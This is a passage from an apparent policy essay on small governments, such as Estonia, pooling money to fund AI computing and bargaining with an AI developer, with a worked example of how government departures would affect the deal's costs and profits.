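The spending commitment may be the hardest of these for small countries. Estonia plans to spend up to €20 million between 2028 and 2032, or about €4 million a year, in a €10 billion joint purchase of AI computing by 18 EU countries and the Commission, according to ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive*. That is a fifth of what each government spends in this example, so a coalition of countries like Estonia would need many more than six members.

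Once the governments commit for three years, they also can't threaten to leave whenever they are dissatisfied. They can withhold payments instead, and a serious breach should release them from the commitment.

With the extra €1 million from each government, the deal could survive the loss of one government during the negotiations. Without it, the terms would cost the developer €29 million, and the developer would refuse if one government's departure cut the profit at stake to €25 million. With contributions from the remaining five, the net cost would be €24 million and the developer would still agree. If a second government left, the net cost would be €25 million against €20 million in profit, and the coalition would have to give up the test.
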